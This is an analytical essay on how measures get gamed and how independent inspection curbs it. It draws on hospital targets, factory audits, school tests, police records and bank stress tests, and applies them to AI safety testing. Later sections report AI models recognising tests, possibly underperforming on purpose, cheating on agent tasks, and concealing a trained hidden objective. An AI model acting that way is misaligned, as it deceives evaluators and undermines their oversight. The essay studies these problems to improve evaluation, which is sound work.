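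These rules make sense for tests of mathematics but are too narrow for tests of conduct. In ten of the 39 cheating cases that Chen and colleagues found, the agent had written new training examples in the format of a test, which a search for copied questions would not catch. Such a search would also miss exercises that a well-meaning developer wrote in the style of a failed safety test to fix the failure. A better rule would reserve whole types of test and forbid training on anything like them.

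### Compared with the school test

Testers can give a model the public test and a newly written equivalent on the same afternoon, then repeat both a hundred times without tiring it, which they couldn't do with a class of pupils. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count. That problem doesn't arise with a model, although it might deliberately underperform if it detected the purpose of the test.

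Running a model repeatedly on the same test doesn't make up for having too few questions. If a model solves half of 20 problems, its score has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points as an estimate of how well it would do on similar problems. Running it again gives a more precise measure of how it does on those 20 but shows very little about how it would do on others. Each run on a developer's servers also gives the developer another chance to collect the questions, and each reported score gives it another chance to tune the model or pick a version that got lucky.

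NAEP largely avoids these problems because a state can't test several groups of pupils and publish only the best result, and no teacher's job depends on the score. A held-out test is most like NAEP when an outside organisation writes it, runs it once on the finished model and publishes the result whatever it is. Such a test can measure ability better than NAEP, whose results are too noisy to show much about one state over two years. It is worse at measuring conduct, because a model could get full marks just by recognising the test, which pupils taking NAEP can't do.

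## Does using several indicators, or changing them, stop gaming?

A secret test becomes less useful with each use, because the people tested can often work out from their results what it covers. Designers therefore need other ways to protect an indicator. Manheim describes four strategies, including secrecy, and each has a drawback.

Secrecy works when people understand the goal but don't know the exact measure. Pupils can prepare for an exam without seeing the questions, as long as they know which subject it covers. A measure won't stay secret for long if people need regular feedback on it, so Manheim thinks secrecy is most useful for a measure that is used once and then replaced.

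Randomisation leaves part of the measure to chance, for example by drawing lots to decide how much each task counts. This makes gaming any one task less rewarding. But random weights don't reflect how much each task matters, and two people who do equally good work may receive different rewards. Ederer and colleagues worked out when such hidden weights are worth using.

Diversification means adding measures for work that nobody measured before. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep its art lessons. But the designer has to work out how people could game each new measure, and staff may lose track of what matters most.

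The remaining strategy is to choose the measure after people have done the work. They can't prepare for a measure that doesn't exist yet, but they also learn too late what they should have done better. Whoever chooses the measure can also favour their friends. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party, or fixing a list of measures in advance and allowing the chooser only to drop or reweight them.

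Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. According to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a statistical method applied to old death records would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when under suspicion, and would probably have stayed below any threshold that doctors knew about. The old records were useful because he didn't know anyone would analyse them this way.

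AI developers can do something similar with stored conversations. If they think of a new kind of misbehaviour today, they can search last year's records for it, and the model that produced those records can't have adjusted its behaviour to the search. The advantage shrinks if they train the next model on what they find.

### Fifty targets for English hospitals

From 2001, the Department of Health gave each health service organisation in England, known as a trust, an annual star rating. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. The government published the results to shame poor performers, and managers with bad results risked losing their jobs.

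Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became a key part of the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The target itself had not changed, so the improvement probably came from the higher stakes.

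Wales also assessed its hospitals, but it didn't concentrate on a few key targets, publish results to shame managers, or attach direct rewards and penalties. In March 2003, 16% of patients on Welsh waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with almost none in England. The figures were 10% in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings either. The four countries differed in other ways, but the gap is large. The writer Nicholas Timmins later said he had "no doubt" that the English approach worked on waiting times, according to LSE's account of Bevan's research.

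Some of the improvement was false, though. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Some trusts' records showed a spike of calls answered in just under eight minutes and a shortage of calls answered just after. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as a life-threatening emergency, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

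Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay the ambulances' response to the next emergency. To meet a target of moving patients from a trolley into a bed within 12 hours, some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

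In the worst example Bevan and Hood describe, an eye clinic met its target for new patients without falsifying any figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Patient surveys served as a rough audit of the official figures. In 2002/03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. In 2004/05, 77% did, compared with an official figure of 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why they would have become more likely to underestimate it over two years. Emergency care therefore probably did get faster, though it was still slower than the hospitals reported.

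Having 50 kinds of target didn't prevent any of this, partly because many of them relied on data that the trusts supplied themselves and nobody audited systematically. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. The targets also did little to measure whether treatment worked. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

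Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make assessment less predictable. The government would publish its procedures in advance and its full methods afterwards, without telling managers beforehand exactly what it would check or when. Similarly, drivers often know where speed cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed will trigger them. Bevan and Hood also recommended better data audits and some random visits. Their suggestions are reasonable, but the health service was moving towards self-assessment at the time, so we can't tell from its record whether they would have worked.

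### When do more indicators help?

Suppose a bad school has a 20% chance of passing any one test by cheating. If it takes three tests with unrelated weaknesses, its chance of passing all of them this way is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the school keeps all three papers in the same unlocked cupboard, staff who can see one can see the others, and the chance is still 20%. Manheim makes the same point about cheating and adds that extra tests take up more class time.

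Most indicators are somewhere between these extremes. If each of *n* indicators has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. With a typical error of 10 points on each indicator, the average has these errors:

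| Number of indicators | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, 25 indicators do about as well as two unrelated ones, and adding another 75 hardly helps. The formula also overstates how well adding indicators protects against gaming, because it assumes that errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If gaming adds ten points to every indicator, it adds ten points to the average, however many indicators there are.

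### Changing the questions and comparing the years

Another remedy is to keep one test but change its questions. If American teachers focus on the skills that state tests usually assess, as Jennings and Bearak's evidence suggests, adding a second, equally predictable test would mostly give them more skills to drill.

If a test covers the same 20 skills from a 40-skill syllabus every year, a teacher can teach only those and the class can get full marks. If the test draws 20 skills at random, the same class will average 50%, which correctly measures how much of the syllabus it knows.

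But random selection makes results harder to compare. The draw will sometimes favour the skills this class has learned, so the class's score will typically be off by about eight points. A school could score 58% one year and 42% the next without any change in its teaching. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones.

When a test changes, test makers can try to keep scores comparable across years by giving both versions to the same pupils in the year of the change. Suppose the pupils average 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one. If the new test is simply harder, adding ten points to its scores makes the years comparable. But if teachers had coached the pupils for the old test, the ten-point gap may be inflation in the old scores, and adding ten points would carry that inflation over to the new ones. Test makers can't tell which is true from these two results alone.

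### Should banks know how their regulator will test them?

There is an ongoing dispute in US bank regulation about how much of a test to reveal. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to check every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%.

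The Federal Reserve's own models estimate how much each bank would lose. Since 2020, the results have also helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank must have. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 9% of its risk-adjusted assets, its extra requirement is based on that three-point fall plus a year of planned dividends. So every bank has a strong interest in the details of the models, which the Federal Reserve had only partly described.

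In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to propose publishing full documentation of its stress test models every year and inviting comments on important changes. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks could plan better if they understood what determined their requirements, and might then lend more. In a statement published on the day of the vote (Federal Reserve, 2025), one supporter added that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and that public feedback would improve the models. Secret models can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot correct, as FrontierMath's secret problems did.

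Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposed changes. He had earlier compared full disclosure of the models to handing out an exam in advance, in a speech summarised in *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Suppose two kinds of loan would both lose 10% in a real recession, but the model predicts a 10% loss on the first and only 6% on the second. A bank with $100 billion in the first kind could swap half of it for the second and reduce its predicted loss from $10 billion to $8 billion without becoming safer. If many banks did this, they would all own a lot of the same loans with underestimated risks.

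Barr also expected banks to complain about assumptions that were too harsh and say nothing about those that were too lenient, so their comments would gradually weaken the test. And the board can't make the models secret again if disclosure turns out badly.

The timing of disclosure matters as much as the amount. The test starts from each bank's accounts on a particular date, and ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the proposal would move this date from the end of December to the end of September. If the board then publishes a scenario in October, as it did for 2026, banks will see it too late to rearrange the accounts used in the test. Brazil's auditors likewise examine money that a town has already spent. But much of what banks learn about the models will still be useful the following September.

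The board finalised the changes on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one, as the journalist Kyle Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr dissented again. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals. The final rules set the models for the 2027 test. From 2028, each bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total.

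Two details could limit gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. A bank that has prepared for one shock may therefore still do badly, unless the same precaution works against both. Averaging also means that a temporary precaution must be in place two years running to have its full effect, though requirements will also rise more slowly when a bank really has become riskier.

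Nobody yet knows how much gaming there will be. Barr noted that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but included no estimate of its effect on capital. Separately, he estimated that changes to three of the models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. That figure excludes any effect of publishing the models, and the board expected changes to another model to offset most of it.

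### Fresh and altered questions for AI

AI testers can replace questions much more easily than a central bank can replace its models. One method uses only material that appeared after a model's training data ended, such as problems from recent programming contests, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The next model might, so testers have to keep adding new problems.

Comparing results over time is also easier with AI than with school exams, because testers can run last year's model on this year's questions, as long as its developer still makes it available. If the old model scores 60% and the new one 70% on the same fresh questions, the ten-point gap can't be due to a change in the difficulty of the questions.

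Replacing test questions with new ones has limits. Singh and colleagues showed that training on the style of a test can raise a model's scores on questions it has never seen. Testers who write new questions in a hurry also have less time to find mistakes in them. A new honesty test may be just as recognisable as the old one.

Testers can also ask the same question in several slightly different ways. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. On average, each of the five was unreliable on about 76 questions, but testers would have seen only about 16 mistakes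 from a single try.

Memorised answers could cause such a drop, but so could ordinary lapses. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five attempts right only about 86% of the time. If it always failed on the same questions, however they were worded, there would be no drop, so the result shows that many of the mistakes depend on the attempt or the wording. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which also suggests that much of the problem was a real weakness and not just unfamiliar wording.

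Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst often matters more for safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time does little to stop someone who can reword the request 50 times.

### Do 25 safety tests count as 25?

Developers and outside testers usually run many safety tests. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) shows large differences between models:

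| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An average over 25 scenarios can hide where a model cheats. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same 4% average as one that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others. The second model would be safe for most work but very unreliable for one kind, so a buyer needs the result for each scenario as well as the average.

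Using several scenarios makes it less likely that a low score is due to one badly designed task. But if a model recognises all 25 as tests and behaves better for that reason, the scenarios share a weakness. By the formula above, *n* tests whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated tests. At a correlation of 0.2, 25 scenarios are worth about four unrelated ones, and at 0.5 they are worth about two. Nobody has published the real correlation for these scenarios, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the benefit could disappear.

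There is some reason to fear that it is high, since GPT-5.2 could identify almost all traditional tests, whatever their subject. But Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that recognition affects some kinds of safety test much more than others.

The weakness mostly affects good results. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, so either it didn't recognise those scenarios as tests or recognising them didn't stop it. The cheating is worth fixing in either case. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is harder to interpret, because a model could get it either by being honest or by recognising every scenario as a test.

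Tests can share weaknesses other than recognition. If the same AI model grades every scenario, any type of cheating it fails to detect will be missing from all 25 results. A public tracker also gives developers a reason to improve their scores on its particular scenarios. Replacing the scenarios regularly would help, but not if Gray Swan kept the same grader and recognisable style.

Testers would therefore often do better to add a different kind of check than another scenario of the same kind. Suppose a badly behaved model has a 50% chance of recognising all the honeypots in a family and otherwise recognises none, and that any honeypot it doesn't recognise will catch it. Twenty honeypots from that family would still miss it half the time. One honeypot combined with an unrelated check that also misses half of bad models would miss it only a quarter of the time.

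Replaying real work is a promising complement to honeypots because the two methods have different main weaknesses. OpenAI replayed coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra that more honeypots built around hacking puzzles might never have revealed.

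## Did independent inspectors report what they found?

All of these checks rely on someone to carry them out and report the result honestly, and inspectors may have good reasons not to. People often call an inspector "independent" without saying in what way. It helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who appoints the inspector? If the factory does, an auditor who reports bad news may not get hired again.
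- Who pays? A low fee may not even cover the cost of looking properly.
- Who grants access? An inspector who needs an invitation sees what the host has prepared.
- Who publishes the findings? A truthful report does little good in a locked drawer.
- Who checks the inspector? Without a second look, nobody can tell a careful report from an invented one.

An inspector can be independent in some of these ways and not in others, and it isn't obvious which of them matter most.

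### Auditors who worked for the factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the system's rules, auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports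 too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they moved about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
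- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors had not been told to expect them.

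The old reports were largely made up. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors who invented a figure seem to have chosen one that would pass without looking too good.

The new system removed most of the false reports. These figures cover all the pollutants together:

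| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the reform didn't work by finding more honest auditors. Their assigned audits were also a very poor guide to the rest of their work.

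Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that emissions from factories in the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, so the factories can't have been cutting pollution only while auditors were visiting. Most of the improvement was in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, though, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. When the regulator took action over a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average reduction is somewhat uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the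 top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change on its own, but they do offer some clues about the separate effects.

Higher pay probably wasn't enough by itself. An auditor who started taking the measurements instead of skipping them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and earned about 21,000 more. Auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings, as long as nobody checked.

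Paying for accuracy probably helped. In the reformed group, reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. Reported pollution under the old system showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused it.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, repeat readings would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If a central office assigned the auditors but paid them too little, they couldn't afford to do the work. A regulator of factories or AI companies that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't count on the same results.

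After the reform, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the day and switch them off afterwards. The trial also lasted only two years. The engineering colleges were honest enough to expose the auditors, but Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might start colluding with them if the system became permanent.

### Strangers in Italian classrooms

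Italy's national testing institute, INVALSI, ran a similar comparison in schools without setting out to study cheating. In the 2009–10 school year it tested every second- and fifth-grade pupil in Italian and mathematics, about 30,000 classes per grade. It sent external examiners to 2,000 randomly chosen classes in each grade, mainly to get reliable data for its annual report. The examiners watched the test, copied the pupils' answers onto the official sheets and sent them to INVALSI. In the other classes, another teacher from the same school ran the test and filled in the sheets with the class's own teacher.

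In *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco used the random choice of classes to measure the examiners' effect on scores. In fifth-grade mathematics, pupils at schools with no examiner got 65.1% of the answers right. An examiner's presence lowered a class's score by 3.6 percentage points, and by 5.4 points in second grade.

Scores also fell in classes without an examiner if another class in the same school had one. In fifth-grade mathematics, they fell by about 0.8 points. The last column below subtracts the estimated fall from the score in schools without an examiner, so its figures are approximate.

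| Region | Score in schools without an examiner | Fall in other classes at a school with an examiner | Fall in the examiner's class | Implied score with an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 63.9% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 62.2% |
| Centre | 64.0% | 0.7 | 3.0 | 61.0% |
| South | 66.8% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 60.8% |

Pupils in the South had the highest maths scores in Italy among schools without examiners, but narrowly the lowest when an examiner was in the room. A ministry that relied on the unsupervised scores could have sent extra help to the wrong part of the country.

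Bertoni and colleagues doubt that scores fell because a stranger put the children off. In a questionnaire after the test, pupils in the examiners' classes reported being no more anxious than others and, if anything, slightly calmer. Their test answers also varied more from pupil to pupil, as would happen if fewer of them were copying from each other or from the teacher. In the South, scores fell most among the weakest pupils, who gain most from being given the answers. This isn't direct proof of cheating, but cheating explains the pattern much better than distraction does.

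It's less clear why scores fell in the classes next door. Teachers there may have worried that the examiner would come in, although INVALSI had told them that the examiner would stay in one class. Or they may not have wanted their classes to do suspiciously better than a colleague's supervised one. Scores fell less than a quarter as much as in the examiner's own class, so most of the cheating in the classes next door probably continued.

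Comparing supervised and unsupervised classes within the same school understates inflation, because this spillover makes the unsupervised classes behave a little better than usual. That comparison gives a gap of 2.8 points, while comparing supervised classes with those in schools that no examiner visited gives the full 3.6.

The examiners were mostly retired teachers and teachers from other kinds of school, so they may well have sympathised with the staff. INVALSI looked for suspicious patterns of answers in the supervised classes and found no evidence of cheating. If some examiners did help the pupils, the true inflation in unsupervised classes was larger than these estimates. The tests had no formal consequences for anyone, but many teachers expected the results might one day count against them, and schools cared about their reputations. Those concerns seem to have been enough to inflate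 scores, as with the tests behind the Lake Wobegon effect.

### Crimes that the police didn't write down

Police records in England and Wales, unlike the American ones Campbell described, can be compared with two other sources. A large household survey asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. And when people report an incident, police forces log it before deciding whether to record a crime.

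By 2013 the police figures had been diverging from the survey for about a decade. Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that the lack of regular audits since 2007–08 had been a concern for years. Serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

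In January 2014 the authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, which shows that readers can trust the quality of the statistics, from the police figures. They remained official statistics, but the Office for National Statistics had to meet 16 requirements to get the label back. A year later, the National Statistician reported good progress on these requirements in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015).

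Meanwhile, the police inspectorate, then called HMIC, was going through the logs of all 43 forces. In *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), it estimated that the police were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape.

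The inspectors found relatively little hard evidence of dishonesty, so this may not all have been gaming. Some forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past, but HMIC put most of the blame on poor supervision and on officers who didn't know the rules. However, a force has little reason to teach the rules better when failing to record crimes makes it look good.

The inspectors kept coming back, and the records improved. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, a 2025 report from the same inspectorate under its present name, gives these estimates:

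| Type of crime | Share recorded, 2014 | Share recorded, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% |

Part of this improvement came about because the Home Office changed what counts under its recording rules in 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* warns that later results aren't comparable with earlier ones. The safer comparison stops at the 2021–22 inspections, when forces recorded 92.4% of crimes, which is still a rise of about 12 percentage points.

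The statistics regulator calls external audits a key driver of the improvement, and all nine forces it interviewed agreed. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from Gujarat, because the inspectorate didn't leave a random half of the forces uninspected for comparison. Forces also made other changes, such as separating the staff who record crimes from the staff who monitor performance, though some did so because of what inspectors had told them.

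The improvement doesn't always last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but only 85.6% at its next inspection in 2021–22, and Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. Inspectors look at calls that the force has already logged, which is a strength. But they sample records from only the latest three months and visit each force every three to five years, so a good result can go out of date long before they return.

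The headline rate also depends on where inspectors look. They sample the types of incident in which they expect to find crimes. In a separate check of cases closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, they found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes. They also found some officers recording crimes "just in case", and estimated that 2.3% of recorded crimes shouldn't have been recorded. Pressure to miss fewer crimes may have encouraged this, although HMICFRS attributes it partly to unfamiliarity with the rules.

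Readers of the police figures could have mistaken better recording for a rise in crime. If people had reported the same number of crimes throughout, the increase in the recording rate from 80.5% to 92.4% would have raised recorded crime by about 15%. Meanwhile, the household survey showed crime continuing to fall.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* reports that the police figures had still not regained their accreditation in 2024, apart from a separate series on homicide. By then the household survey had temporarily lost its accreditation because too few people were answering it, which shows that an audit test also needs maintenance.

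The police inspectorate isn't fully independent of government. The Home Secretary, who would presumably like crime figures to be low, approved the 2013–14 inspection programme. The chief inspector also sends the Home Secretary an annual assessment, according to HMICFRS's *State of Policing*. But chief constables don't choose their inspectors, and the inspectorate has legal powers to monitor every force and publishes what it finds. In this case, independence from the police was enough to produce a very unflattering report.

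The UK Statistics Authority, the watchdog over the figures, did less well. It had been independent all along, but the committee of MPs criticised it for a "long-standing failure" to examine the police figures thoroughly.

### When schools prepare for the inspector

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, doesn't need money or permission from the schools it inspects, and it publishes its reports. The difficulty is that so much depends on its verdicts. Until 2024 it gave each state school an overall grade: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Parents used these grades to choose schools, and a head teacher could lose their job over an inadequate one.

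Schools therefore prepared for inspections. They usually got only a day's notice, but they knew roughly when a visit was due. Some paid consultants to run practice inspections, known as "mocksteds". These may uncover real problems, but they also take time away from teaching and help a school look good during a two-day visit. Hospital staff similarly seem to raise their standards while surveyors are present.

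In January 2023 Ruth Perry, the head of a primary school in Reading, took her own life after inspectors decided to downgrade the school from outstanding to inadequate. They had rated the teaching good but gave the lower overall grade because of failings in safeguarding. A coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death.

The government abolished the single overall grade for state schools in September 2024. Since November 2025, Ofsted has issued report cards with separate grades for areas such as achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Inspectors decide separately whether a school meets safeguarding standards. Parents can now see when a school teaches well but has a problem elsewhere. But schools can still prepare for inspections that award six grades, and teaching unions objected that the new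 system could add to the pressure.

There is also some good evidence in favor of inspection. The economist Iftikhar Hussain compared primary schools that failed an Ofsted inspection early in the school year with schools that failed after that year's national tests. Only the early group had time to react before the tests. Its pupils did better, and the gains lasted into secondary school. Coaching for the primary tests should have worn off by then, so the children had probably learned more. Hussain also found that inspectors' grades helped to tell better schools from worse ones with similar test scores.

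England also tried inspecting less, exempting most outstanding schools from routine inspections from 2012 to 2020. When Ofsted returned in 2021–22, more than four in five of the exempt schools it fully inspected lost the top grade, and about a fifth fell below good. These figures probably overstate the decline among exempt schools in general, because Ofsted started with the schools it hadn't visited for longest and its criteria had changed. Even so, many parents had been choosing schools based on inspections done before their children were born.

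## Can outside testers of AI be independent and well informed?

Ofsted can inspect a school without the head teacher's consent. Outside testers of AI mostly work by invitation, because unreleased models and their training records are on the developers' computers.

### Who the testers are

Governments run two of the best-known testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses a client by reporting bad news. But both have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models before release, so a company that disliked a report could be slower to cooperate next time.

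The best-known private tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR uses this access for its own research and engineering as well as for testing.

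Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risks. Faculty, a specialist AI business within the large consulting company Accenture, also evaluates models.

The time outside testers get varies widely. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while METR spent 11 weeks on a single question about Anthropic in 2026.

The right to publish varies too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that the company is developing:

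| Tier | What evaluators see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More of the company's information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact |

SecureBio is in the first tier and METR in the third. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed.

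### What different kinds of access can show

The simplest kind of access lets testers send a model questions and read its answers. That can be enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, or that it lies in some situation. It is much less useful for finding out why a model behaved well.

Testers can judge a model's behavior better when they can read its reasoning. The UK institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so it couldn't tell whether the model had suspected a test. METR also tested GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

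OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Such answers can cover things that no test reveals, including whether the developer penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, but the tester has to trust that the answers are true.

Testers with access to a model's internals can try steering, which Anthropic used to weaken its models' sense that a situation was fake. With access to training data and company records, they can also check whether the developer trained the model on exercises that resemble the tests it passed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks outsiders badly need to know this, and notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment tests it reports.

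An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim. They trained it on invented documents describing supposed quirks of the software that scores AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to cater to those quirks, whatever the user wanted, and not to reveal that it was doing so.

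Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. Three could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

One team's failure is weak evidence, since the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The training data was also unusually revealing. The researchers had planted the aim using documents that described the quirks, so a team that searched the data could find text that came close to stating the aim. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. Still, a model that conceals something in conversation should be easier to expose if testers can examine more than the conversation.

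Testers who can see little beyond a model's behaviour sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. Apollo spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra and could not reach one, because the model so often voiced suspicion of the tests. Apollo had a similar problem earlier in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, which was more honest than giving the model a pass, but Anthropic released the model without one.

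### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. The assessment involved much more than talking to a model.

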